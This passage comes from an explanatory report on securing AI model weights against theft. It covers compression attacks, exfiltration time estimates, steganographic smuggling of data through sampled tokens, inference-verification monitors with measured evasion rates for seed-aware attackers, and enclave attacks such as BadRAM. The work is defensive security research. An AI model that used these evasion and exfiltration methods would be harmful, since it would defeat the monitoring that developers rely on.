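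According to the update record in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. But in October, after building prototypes to learn how much isolation would reduce productivity, it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

### Why a thief can compress further than a developer

A thief can compress the weights to much less than the multiple terabytes they take up in the developer's storage before sending them out. Developers often compress weights two- to fourfold to make a model cheaper to run. Going much further is difficult for them because the server has to work with the compressed weights quickly for every token. A thief only has to decompress the copy once and can take weeks to do it. If compression has damaged the model, the thief can repair much of the damage with further training,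 which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, measured how much this freedom improves compression. They divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a table of typical groups. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, rebuilt the model and trained it further. They tested two Alibaba models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion 16-bit weights, and compared the results with AQLM, a leading method for models that have to run in compressed form.

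The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Score, thief's method | Score, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5 | |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | none | 70.5 | |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 65.6 |
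| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 14-fold compression (Brown and colleagues call it 16-fold), while AQLM reduced its score to chance. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens of training, about one seven-thousandth of the amount used to train the original model. To check that this training hadn't retaught the model from scratch, Brown and colleagues trained random weights the same way, and these scored 25.6.

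The exam understates the damage. At 14-fold compression, the model's error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69 on a logarithmic scale, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before.

The 7-billion-weight model did worse, losing 5 points at fivefold compression, about the same as with AQLM, and 22 points at 11-fold. But the team repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so the losses may be due more to insufficient repair than to excessive compression.

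Brown and colleagues also claim that attackers could reach 100-fold compression, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The team compressed Meta's Llama-3-70B 160-fold and found that the rebuilt weights stayed close to the originals. They lacked the resources to test how well the rebuilt model worked, and a small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee good answers. They did test a much smaller model, with 70 million weights, and its quality began to fall sharply at around half a bit per weight, or 32-fold compression.

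For the example model, 14-fold compression gives a copy of about 140 gigabytes, compared with the 500 gigabytes that RAND told defenders to assume. Nobody has shown that a model with a trillion weights would still work after this much compression, and the largest model that Brown and colleagues tested fully is over 100 times smaller. But defenders have to assume some compression factor when they set a limit, and four now looks too low.

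### What the time estimates assume

Brown and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to steal a model with 1.8 trillion weights, roughly like GPT-4, from a public service. Their attacker has broken into the server and can read the weights, but cannot enter the building. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker must hide the stolen data in ordinary answers to fake accounts. At the top of the range they consider, the attacker runs 200,000 such accounts, 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. They also assume 32-fold compression, which is more than any setting in the table above.

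Their formula is the same as the one given earlier, with the usable rate split into data per user, number of accounts and hidden share. With their figures it gives these times:

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
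| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

According to the paper's summary, compression cuts the time needed to steal the weights from months to days, which matches the second row. A service that sends only text would still have about six months to notice the theft. A service that sends video would be at risk even if the thief didn't compress the weights.

The team also assumed that the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day. Compression then raises the attacker's chance of stealing the weights through a text-only service from 0.2 percent to 83 percent. If the daily chance of detection were 1 percent, the compressed theft through text would succeed only 15 percent of the time, but the 3.7-day theft would still succeed 96 percent of the time. Better monitoring therefore helps most where the limit already makes the theft slow. Brown and colleagues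 concede that a more active attacker would probably be easier to detect, which their fixed percentage ignores. They also leave out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers, which a defender might notice.

### Altering the weights themselves

One response is to make the weights harder to compress. Compression works by finding regularities, so Brown and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on another 100 million tokens while penalising correlations between the rows of its weight matrices. The model performed its task as well as before, but the compressed copy had to be 3 to 10 percent larger for the same accuracy. That would lengthen the 28-hour theft in the example above by at most three hours. An attacker who knew about the defence could wait the extra time or look for a compression method that uses other regularities.

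Buck Shlegeris proposed a second idea in 2023, which is to keep changing the weights without changing the model's behavior. This is possible because different weights can produce the same result. For example, if part of a model uses the product of two matrices, A and B, the server can replace them with AM and M⁻¹B for any invertible matrix M without changing the product. A thief who copies the weights piece by piece over several weeks would then hold pieces from different versions, which don't fit together. The change takes little computing, but the server has to clear its memory and load new weights each time.

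Shlegeris himself pointed out a weakness in the defence. Because the product never changes, an attacker can use it to convert every version into one standard form. Brown and colleagues tried this on a single layer and got it working inside a smaller model after a few dozen steps of training. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder, so they have not shown the full attack, but they conclude that changing the weights is insufficient on its own. They also tried adding noise to the weights, which made the attacker's reconstruction errors nearly 50 percent larger but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 percent. They expect that a skilled attacker could filter the noise out. Greenblatt, who also recommends changing the weights, claims only that it forces the attacker either to do the conversion on the victim's servers after every change, which may be hard to do quietly, or to send much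 more data.

Brown and colleagues favour forensic watermarks, which help the owner learn where and when a stolen copy leaked but don't prevent theft. The defender makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights to encode a 128-bit message, such as the time and the server, which the owner can read if a stolen copy turns up. Adding the watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a data-centre GPU. The team then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens and could still read the whole message, because an error-correcting code repaired the few damaged bits.

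This test was mild compared with the attack in the same paper, where the thief compresses the weights to about one bit each and retrains the model on a billion tokens, some 800 times as many as the test used. The test also did not include deliberate attempts to remove the mark, which a thief who knows of it has good reason to make. The owner also needs access to the stolen weights to read the message. The owner may well get that access if a criminal sells copies, but an intelligence service that runs the model in its own data centre will not hand over a copy. Watermarks are still cheap enough to be worth adding, as long as nobody counts them as protection against a state.

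### Tighter limits and honest traffic

A defender can respond to compression by lowering the limit. To offset 20-fold compression in the illustrative theft, the defender has to cut the usable rate from 1 megabyte a second to 50 kilobytes. If that were the cap on all outgoing traffic, it would allow 10 pages of uncompressed text a day for about 144,000 users, far fewer than the 100 million that Brown and colleagues assume.

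Limits inside the data centre can help with images, voice and video. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that run the language model from those that produce media and send the finished answers to users. The link between them can then be narrow, because it only has to carry the language model's own output. They estimate that this moves a video service from the last row of the table to the first. The developer has to split up its systems, and the separation doesn't work for a model that generates the images or video itself. An attacker who knew about the narrow link would look for another copy of the weights on the media servers' side of it.

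The servers have to send out text in any case, so the remaining option is to compress it. Rinberg and colleagues, whose team includes two Anthropic employees, tested how far text can be compressed. They compressed real chatbot answers about tenfold losslessly, using a small model adapted to the topic of each conversation. They reached 26- to 29-fold when they let a model rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible.

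Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model drafts an answer and asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model returns only a yes or no to each, and the small model revises its draft. On the harder tests, this corrected between 7 and 38 percent of the answers that the small model had got wrong and the large model had got right. But much of the gain came from the questioning itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the small model corrected 7.9 percent of these answers with the large model's help and 6.5 percent when it answered its own questions. The large model could also see the correct solution when it replied, which it couldn't in real use. A company that used this method would protect its best model, but its customers would get answers close in quality to the small model's.

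Even good compression may not be enough for a popular service, because the defender can't set the limit below the traffic that paying customers need. If a hundred million people each receive 10 pages a day, the total is roughly 670 billion tokens, or 1.3 terabytes at two bytes a token. At that rate, the model would write Greenblatt's 20 trillion tokens in about a month. Tenfold compression reduces the daily traffic to 130 gigabytes, which is still more than the 100 gigabytes of the compressed example model. At 0.1 bits per token, the traffic would be about 8 gigabytes a day, and a thief who could use all of it would need about 12 days to copy the compressed model.

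The scheme works much better for a model with few outside users. Greenblatt suggests placing researchers who use a model heavily in a building next to its servers, with a second limit on what leaves that building, because much of their data can stay inside. He thinks the method would protect cheap, popular models less well, since they generate far more text for their size. Under any such limit, an intruder could still run the model on the developer's own machines and send out only the answers, although Greenblatt considers this less harmful than losing the weights.

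When honest traffic is larger than a compressed copy of the weights, a defender cannot detect theft by counting bytes. The thief can stay within the limit by hiding stolen data in permitted answers, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes. The defender then has to check the answers themselves.

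## Checking a model's outputs for smuggled data

Inference servers, which run a model for its users, have to send out text. Their owners normally assume that each response contains only the model's answer, and an intruder who controls the server can exploit this assumption by hiding data in the responses.

### How an answer can carry hidden data

A small program called a sampler draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the model has written "The forecast for tomorrow is" and considers "sunny" and "warm" almost equally likely, so that either word would look normal to a reader. An intruder who has taken over the sampler could agree on a code with an accomplice posing as a customer, in which "sunny" stands for 0 and "warm" for 1. Enough such choices can transmit any file. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking material is called steganography.

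In their 2025 paper on verifying inference, Rinberg and colleagues discuss two filters for smuggled data that take little compute. One flags suspicious patterns such as long runs of digits, and the other flags text that a reference model finds improbable. An attacker who chooses only among plausible tokens can get past both. Better filters may not help much, because Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002 that, if ordinary cryptography works at all, messages can be hidden in output that no practical test can distinguish from honest output. But their proof applies only when the honest output is random, and a model's owner can remove nearly all of that randomness.

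### Replaying an answer with the same seed

The sampler gets its randomness from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. Many servers use them in a method called the Gumbel-max trick. The model gives each token a score, which is higher for more probable tokens, the generator supplies a random number for each token, and the server returns the token with the highest total:

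total = score + temperature × random number

The temperature setting controls how much the randomness counts. Suppose it is 1, "sunny" has a score of 5.0 and a random number of 0.3, and "warm" has a score of 4.9 and a random number of 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.8, so "warm" wins by 0.5. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat this calculation, so they would know something went wrong if the server returned "sunny".

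Inference verification is based on this comparison. A gateway between the server and its users records every prompt, response and seed. A separate trusted machine, the verifier, picks some of these records at random and recomputes which token the seed should have produced at each position. To do this, it reads in the response as sent and calculates the scores for all positions in one pass. If it wrote a new answer instead, the two texts would continue differently after the first mismatch, and comparing the rest would be pointless. Rinberg and colleagues put the throughput of reading in existing text at three to ten times that of writing new text, so checking an answer takes much less computing time than producing it.

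### Why an honest server doesn't match exactly

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they perform an enormous number of additions for every token. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their parts, and a rounding difference can change which ones.

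The effect on the scores is usually tiny and changes which token is chosen only when two totals are nearly tied. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that over 98 percent of tokens match when the server and the verifier share a seed. Where they differ, there are typically only two or three candidate tokens. Entire responses differ more often, because a single changed token is enough. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on mathematical proofs of correct inference, 4 of 20 repeated runs with the same model, input and seed differed from the first run.

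The amount of noise depends heavily on the circumstances. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and found that the texts branched at about 5 percent of the points where they could have. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machine, the figure was only 0.2 percent.

Software that fixes the order of additions can remove much of the noise on a single type of hardware, and the verifier could then demand an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will still have to accept some mismatches from real services, because these often run on a mix of chips and software. An attacker who knows this will try to hide data in those mismatches.

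### A ceiling on what can get out

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the inference server and has an outside accomplice who sends prompts and reads the answers. The defender has a trusted verifier and a complete log that nobody can alter. The attacker can't predict which responses the verifier will check, and every message that leaves must answer one that came in. The threat model excludes physical theft and side channels, such as encoding data in the timing of responses.

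The paper's assumptions about the seed are less consistent. The main text allows the accomplice to choose it, but an appendix requires that no attacker can influence it. A real system would need the stricter rule, because someone who can choose the seed can choose among different genuine answers to the same prompt, all of which would pass a replay.

They then calculate how much data an attacker could send without being flagged. If the verifier would accept any of *k* tokens at a position, the server's choice there carries at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two. Adding this up over all positions gives an upper limit that holds however the attacker encodes the data. The main attraction of the approach is that the defender doesn't have to guess how an attacker will adapt.

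For each token, the verifier estimates the probability that an honest server would return it under that seed, given rounding noise. If the probability is above a threshold, the token counts as safe. Otherwise the verifier checks how highly the model ranked the token before the random numbers were applied. In the main results, a token in the top 8 counts as suspicious and can carry at most 3 bits. A lower-ranked token counts as dangerous and can carry about 16 bits, the same as a free choice from the whole vocabulary. The verifier uses the ranking because, in tests on the largest model, the probability estimate alone gave the worst possible score to about 0.1 percent of honest tokens.

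The tests covered four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the upper limit on smuggled data was below 0.5 percent of what an unchecked server could send, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. If stealing a 1-terabyte model took about a day without checks, it would take over 200 days with them.

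The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, for this result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or one in 10,000. Even at the lower rate, a large service that checked all of the 670 billion tokens a day estimated in the previous section would falsely flag 67 million of them.

The 200-fold slowdown also somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline is a server that can send any tokens. Such output would be gibberish, and a simple filter would catch it. An attacker who already sticks to plausible text starts from a lower rate, so the method slows them by a smaller factor.

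The ceiling is about 0.08 bits per token (0.5 percent of 16). At that rate, 670 billion tokens a day could carry 6.7 gigabytes. Stealing the example model's 2 terabytes would take about 300 days, and stealing a copy compressed to 140 gigabytes would take about three weeks. Those times assume that the accomplice reads every answer the service sends to anyone. With 0.2 percent of the accounts, the largest share that Brown and colleagues considered, even the compressed copy would take about 29 years. Identity checks that stop one person from opening thousands of accounts therefore make verification much more effective, and Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining the two.

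The team measured the ceiling on ordinary prompts and warned that a motivated attacker might find worse prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) showed that an attacker who also controls the prompts can reduce the slowdown to 60- to 118-fold, compared with 146- to 254-fold on ordinary traffic. Kezins proposed adjusting the verifier's tolerance to the model's uncertainty at each point, but did not test this.

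Checking a random sample of responses can be enough to find an attack. If 1 percent of responses contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. To collect 100 such responses with the same confidence, the defender needs a sample of 12,460. The defender may well need all 100, since rounding noise can explain any single mismatch.

### A score that adds up weak evidence

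Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine flags on individual tokens into a decision about a user or a server. This is hard because a monitor runs indefinitely. If a test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on each response, it has a 92 percent chance of at least one in 250 independent responses. A stricter test would only delay the first false alarm.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) solves this with an e-process, a running score that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 as long as nothing is wrong.

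The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting that the server is dishonest. If the server is honest, the odds are fair or slightly against the gambler, who may get lucky for a while but can't expect to make a profit. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the server is dishonest.

After each response, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contains a telltale mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is the share of honest responses that contain one, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must set before seeing the response. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A telltale mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a response without one halves it. For an honest server the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If an attack causes mismatches in half of all responses,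 the score typically grows 2.75-fold every two responses and passes 200 after about ten or eleven.

The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where α is a small number chosen by the defender. The chance of a false alarm follows from a short argument:

1. Suppose the server is honest, and the gambler stops betting when the score reaches 1/α, or after N responses if it hasn't got there by then.
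2. Stopping early can't make a series of fair or unfavourable bets profitable. The expected value of the score at the end is therefore still at most 1.
3. Let p be the probability that the score reaches 1/α within N responses. When it does, the final score is at least 1/α. Otherwise it is at least 0. The expected value is therefore at least p × 1/α.
4. Since p/α is at most 1, p is at most α.

The argument works for any N, so the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most α, even if the monitor checks the score after every response for years. This result is called Ville's inequality, after the French mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939.

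Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set α to 0.005, which gives an alarm threshold of 200. They estimate q from a limited number of honest responses, using a cautious upper estimate that has at most a 0.5 percent chance of being too low. The overall chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 percent.

Counting every mismatch as telltale would be nearly useless, because between 41 and 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one, depending on the model. Honest mismatches mostly happen when the margin between the two highest totals is small. Roughly 10 to 40 percent of the tokens with the narrowest margins failed to match, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent of those with the widest. The monitor therefore keeps seven scores, each with a different minimum margin for a mismatch to count as telltale, and uses their average. The average of e-processes is also an e-process, so the alarm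 rule still holds.

The guarantee depends on the calibration. The honest responses used to estimate q must come from a server known to be clean, with the same model, hardware, software and mix of prompts as in later monitoring. If an intruder is already there during calibration, the monitor will treat some of the intruder's mismatches as normal. A change in the prompts can also invalidate the estimate, which is a problem when an accomplice writes some of them. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the share of attacks the monitor catches has to be measured by experiment.

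### Attackers with and without the seed

In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the monitor works. They also test the case where the attacker knows the seed, which serves as the key.

An attacker without the seed can see which tokens are plausible but not which one the verifier will expect, or by what margin. Some of the mismatches created by hiding data will therefore have wide margins, where honest mismatches are rare. An attacker who knows the seed can use only near-ties, where honest mismatches are common, but this leaves fewer places to hide data, so less gets sent.

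The team tested four models on sequences of 250 responses. For each setting, they built 1,000 sequences by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 responses, so the sequences weren't independent trials. The table shows how many bits per token the attacker sent and the share of sequences the monitor flagged. The attacker who knew the seed tried three rates.

| Model | Seed unknown | Seed known, lowest rate | Seed known, middle rate | Seed known, highest rate |
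|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 bits, 100% | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.018 bits, 46% | 0.036 bits, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 bits, 100% | 0.010 bits, 6% | 0.026 bits, 100% | 0.047 bits, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 bits, 100% | 0.010 bits, 0% | 0.024 bits, 0% | 0.046 bits, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 bits, 100% | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.017 bits, 0% | 0.030 bits, 0% |

The monitor caught every attacker who lacked the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. When the attacker had the seed, the monitor caught attacks on the first two models at the higher rates but almost never on the last two.

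The last two are mixture-of-experts models. Their honest tokens failed to match about three to four times as often, and more of these mismatches had wide margins, so the attacker had more noise in which to hide data. The changing choice of experts is a plausible cause, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that they can't establish this from four models that also differ in other ways. Each service would have to measure its own noise to determine what the monitor would catch there.

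For comparison, the team tested the classifier by Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token it labeled dangerous. This method missed every attack made without the seed and raised an alarm on every honest sequence used to test that attack. It missed the attacks because the attacker chose tokens that the model ranked highly, which the classifier labels suspicious at worst. It raised false alarms because honest sampling sometimes picks a low-ranked token, where the classifier labels a rounding difference dangerous. The comparison is a bit harsh, since Rinberg and colleagues never proposed raising an alarm over a single token, but it shows that the results depend heavily on the rule for combining the evidence.

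The developer could keep the seed from an attacker by running the sampler on a separate machine, so that the server that computes the scores never sees the random numbers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume the seed will stay secret when an intruder has taken over the whole server, and they treat the attacker who knows it as a stress test.

A developer can also limit the information the accomplice receives. The attacks in the experiment required the service to report the probabilities of the top candidate tokens along with the answer. Anthropic's interface doesn't report these, and Google is phasing them out for its Gemini 3 models. Withholding them would defeat the decoder that the team built, although an attacker could switch to a slower code that needs only the text. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest having the server settle near-ties between tokens by a fixed rule, such as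 alphabetical order, so that fewer positions have more than one acceptable token. They haven't tested this.

### Bulk theft and small secrets

The highest rate on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.03 bits per token, went undetected in all the simulated sequences. At that rate, the example model's 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, would require

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 0.03 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens

A service that writes 670 billion tokens a day would take more than two years to produce the tokens needed to smuggle out the model's weights, and the accomplice would have to read them all. By then the model might well be out of date. Compression would shorten the theft, but the monitor would still have more than 250 responses to examine, so it might catch an attack that short tests missed.

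A 256-bit encryption key, on the other hand, would require only

256 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 8,500 tokens

Sending a 256-bit key would take about 30 responses of the length the model gave in the experiment. The 250 responses in each sequence contained about 70,000 tokens, enough for eight such keys. Even attackers without the seed could have sent more than 256 bits before the median alarm on three of the four models, if their responses were as long as the honest ones. However, the rates Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues give for this attack are ideal estimates, not measured transfers.

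Verification can therefore make bulk theft through text very slow, but it can't reliably protect small secrets. A small secret may be all a thief needs to steal the weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly guarded server and then only has to smuggle out the key. The defence is to keep such keys off the inference servers, in hardware that uses them without revealing them, and to replace them regularly.

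A developer could also hold back every response until the verifier has approved it, and have the server redo any that fail. This would stop flagged responses from reaching the accomplice, but it would also delay responses. Data hidden in mismatches that the verifier allows would still get through.

### Anthropic's prototype

Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-authored both papers, and the company has started to build something similar. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its security targets, it planned to have a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September 2026, which would sign outputs in a way that ties them to a specific set of weights. Anthropic was mainly concerned about very sophisticated attackers who might alter a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals. This is a threat to integrity, whereas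 the two papers are about confidentiality.

On 19 October Anthropic reported that a prototype was running in its production systems, where it tests whether a particular set of weights produced the outputs. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Anthropic now calls the project inference verification because it thinks the old name suggested a narrower approach than the project needs.

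A digital signature is a short code computed from a message with a secret key, and it stops matching if anyone changes the message. Signing can therefore show that tokens weren't altered between machines. It doesn't show that the signing machine generated them correctly, since a compromised server can validly sign a response that contains hidden data. To detect that, the verifier has to replay the computation. The replay is only useful if the record of what the server sent is unaltered, which the verifier can check with the signatures.

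Anthropic's update doesn't include a false-positive rate, the share of traffic checked, or results against a simulated attacker. Catching a rare harmless fault suggests that the system is sensitive, but it doesn't show whether the system would catch an attacker who is trying to avoid detection.

There is better public evidence that replaying can detect a changed model. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly, using at most 300 tokens. They also tried a simpler check based only on the text's average probability. A provider could reduce this check's accuracy to near chance by adjusting one setting, but the comparison by seed still worked. The seed comparison was less reliable for the smallest changes when the provider and the verifier used different chips.

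The same checks can find ordinary bugs, which gives companies a commercial reason to run them. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went undetected for weeks in 2025.

### Who checks the verifier

All of this depends on the verifier working correctly, and an intruder who has taken over the inference servers will probably try to take over the verifier too. The verifier also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives an intruder another place to steal them from.

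The verifier is easier to protect than an inference server. It doesn't have to be fast or answer customers, so its software can be simple and change rarely. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping it almost entirely disconnected and letting out only its verdicts, so stealing weights through it would be very slow. A company could also run several verifiers, each maintained by a different team, or, if it knows when the intruder arrived, use a version of the software from before then.

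Even a perfect verifier only checks that the output came from the approved model. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme gives no protection if the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the trusted copy would do the same. To rule this out, a developer has to examine the model itself before approving it.

Mathematical proofs could reduce the need for a trusted replay. The server would prove that it ran the stated model, and anyone could check the proof without having the weights. *Seal, Then Sample*, which covers models of up to 70 billion weights, reports a run in which a single inference and its proof took about 13.9 hours and checking the proof took 46 seconds. The server divided the computation into 163 pieces and proved only five. If one piece were false, a random choice of five would include it about 3 percent of the time. Such proofs take far too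 long to produce for a chatbot, but they could be useful for occasional audits.

Trust is hardest to arrange between rivals, such as states that have agreed to limit their AI development. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The taps compute hashes of all the traffic, and an inspector can later ask to see the data behind any hash. The design needs no processor that both sides trust. Checking the hashed data afterwards can't deal with codes hidden in the timing or technical headers of messages, so the design also includes a gateway to remove them. Rinberg and colleagues assume that such codes don't exist.

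Petrie and Mühlhäuser (2026) take a similar approach in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*. Their inspector picks outputs at random and asks the operator to show that a permitted computation predicts them well. Better predictions leave less room for hidden data. Kezins argues that this design has the same weakness to hostile prompts as the verifier by Rinberg and colleagues.

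A company that checks its own servers still needs a machine it can trust after an intruder has got into the others, even though it doesn't have to satisfy a rival. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier inside a hardware enclave, in which case the company would have to trust the chip.

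## Hardware enclaves against attacks on memory

A developer who rents servers and relies on an enclave to hide the decrypted model from the data center's operators must also trust the chip. The developer assumes that encrypted memory and a signed report from the processor offer enough protection even when an attacker controls the machine. Between December 2024 and October 2025, researchers defeated these protections four times with equipment costing $1,000 or less. In 2026, another team defeated them on one generation of processors using only software.

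### What an enclave protects

On an ordinary server, the operating system and whoever controls it can read all of the memory. An enclave is a region of memory that the processor prevents both from reading. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025) explains that this lets a cloud company run the chip while the chip's manufacturer secures it and the customer controls the data.

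Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single program. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. In all three, the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. Someone who taps the wires in between should see only encrypted data (ciphertext).

### Attestation from the processor to the GPU

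The owner of the weights also needs to distinguish a real enclave from an ordinary program that imitates one. Attestation serves this purpose, and a typical exchange goes as follows:

1. The processor computes a hash of the code in the enclave.
2. It puts the hash into a report, together with the version of its own firmware (the chip's built-in software) and a public key that the enclave has generated. It signs the report with an attestation key.
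3. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with that of the approved code.
4. If everything matches, the owner encrypts the key to the weights so that only the enclave can open it, and sends it.

Certificates link the attestation key to the manufacturer. Intel signs a certificate for each machine's provisioning key. A small Intel-signed enclave holds this key and uses it to certify the keys that sign individual reports. AMD chips have a separate security processor that signs the reports directly.

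Large models run on GPUs, so the GPU needs attestation too. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's H100 with confidential computing arrived in 2023. Such a GPU signs its own report, which the virtual machine on the main processor checks before it opens an encrypted connection to the GPU and sends the weights. The GPU's main memory is in the same package as its processor, which makes it much harder to tap than a removable module. But the owner of the weights is somewhere else and has to trust the virtual machine to have checked the right GPU, so the GPU's report gives little assurance if the processor's attestation is false.

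### Encryption that repeats itself

The threat model for enclaves used to be stricter. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an attacker who can't get inside the processor's package but can observe or tamper with anything outside it. Its attack leaked most of the sensitive data from a spelling checker and a data-caching program in SGX enclaves. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that earlier work put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, and that operators of enclave services often argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive hardware.

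Meanwhile, memory encryption became weaker. The version of SGX for personal computers mixed in a value that changed with every write, so storing the same data twice produced different ciphertexts. It also detected when someone altered data or put back old data. Intel dropped these protections on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Keeping them would have taken a lot of memory and processing. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of memory, for instance, the example model's 2 terabytes would need 250 gigabytes of counters, which the processor would also have to update and protect.

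Server processors now use deterministic encryption:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The key doesn't change while the machine is running, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose an enclave repeatedly stores a yes-or-no answer at one address. An observer sees only two different ciphertexts there. If they learn one answer, they can read all the later ones without breaking the encryption.

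This kind of dictionary is hard to build for weights, because the encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each of which holds eight two-byte weights and has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Cryptographic keys are more exposed, even though they are random, because a program that signs with a key typically processes it a few bits at a time, and an observer can tell apart the few possible values at each step. Weights aren't entirely safe from such methods, since Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted them through ciphertext patterns.

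### BadRAM and the check at start-up

Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's capacity to the processor. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can alter this figure so that the processor uses addresses beyond the module's real capacity. These extra addresses are aliases for memory already in use under other addresses. SEV-SNP protected the original addresses but not the aliases, so an attacker could overwrite a customer's encrypted memory or restore an older version of it.

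The team used this to defeat SEV-SNP's attestation, so that a tampered-with virtual machine could present the attestation report of an intact one. A press report, *AMD's trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack*, put the hardware at about $10 and the time at a few minutes, for both DDR4 and DDR5 memory (the two most recent standards for servers). The attacker normally needed to handle the memory module once, but in some cases software was enough. The attack did less damage on Intel machines, where it revealed write patterns but not the data, according to heise online's *BadRAM*.

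AMD responded in December 2024 with *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, which describes new firmware for two generations of its EPYC server processors. The firmware checks for aliases, and the attestation report now shows whether that check finished without finding any, so a customer can refuse to send secrets to a machine that hasn't passed. AMD also recommended memory modules that lock the size information.

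This is a good answer to BadRAM. It assumes, though, that memory addresses will keep leading to the same places until the next restart.

### Battering RAM waits until the check is over

In September 2025, several of the same researchers challenged that assumption with Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. According to the team, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the device passes every check at start-up and turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch". It then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

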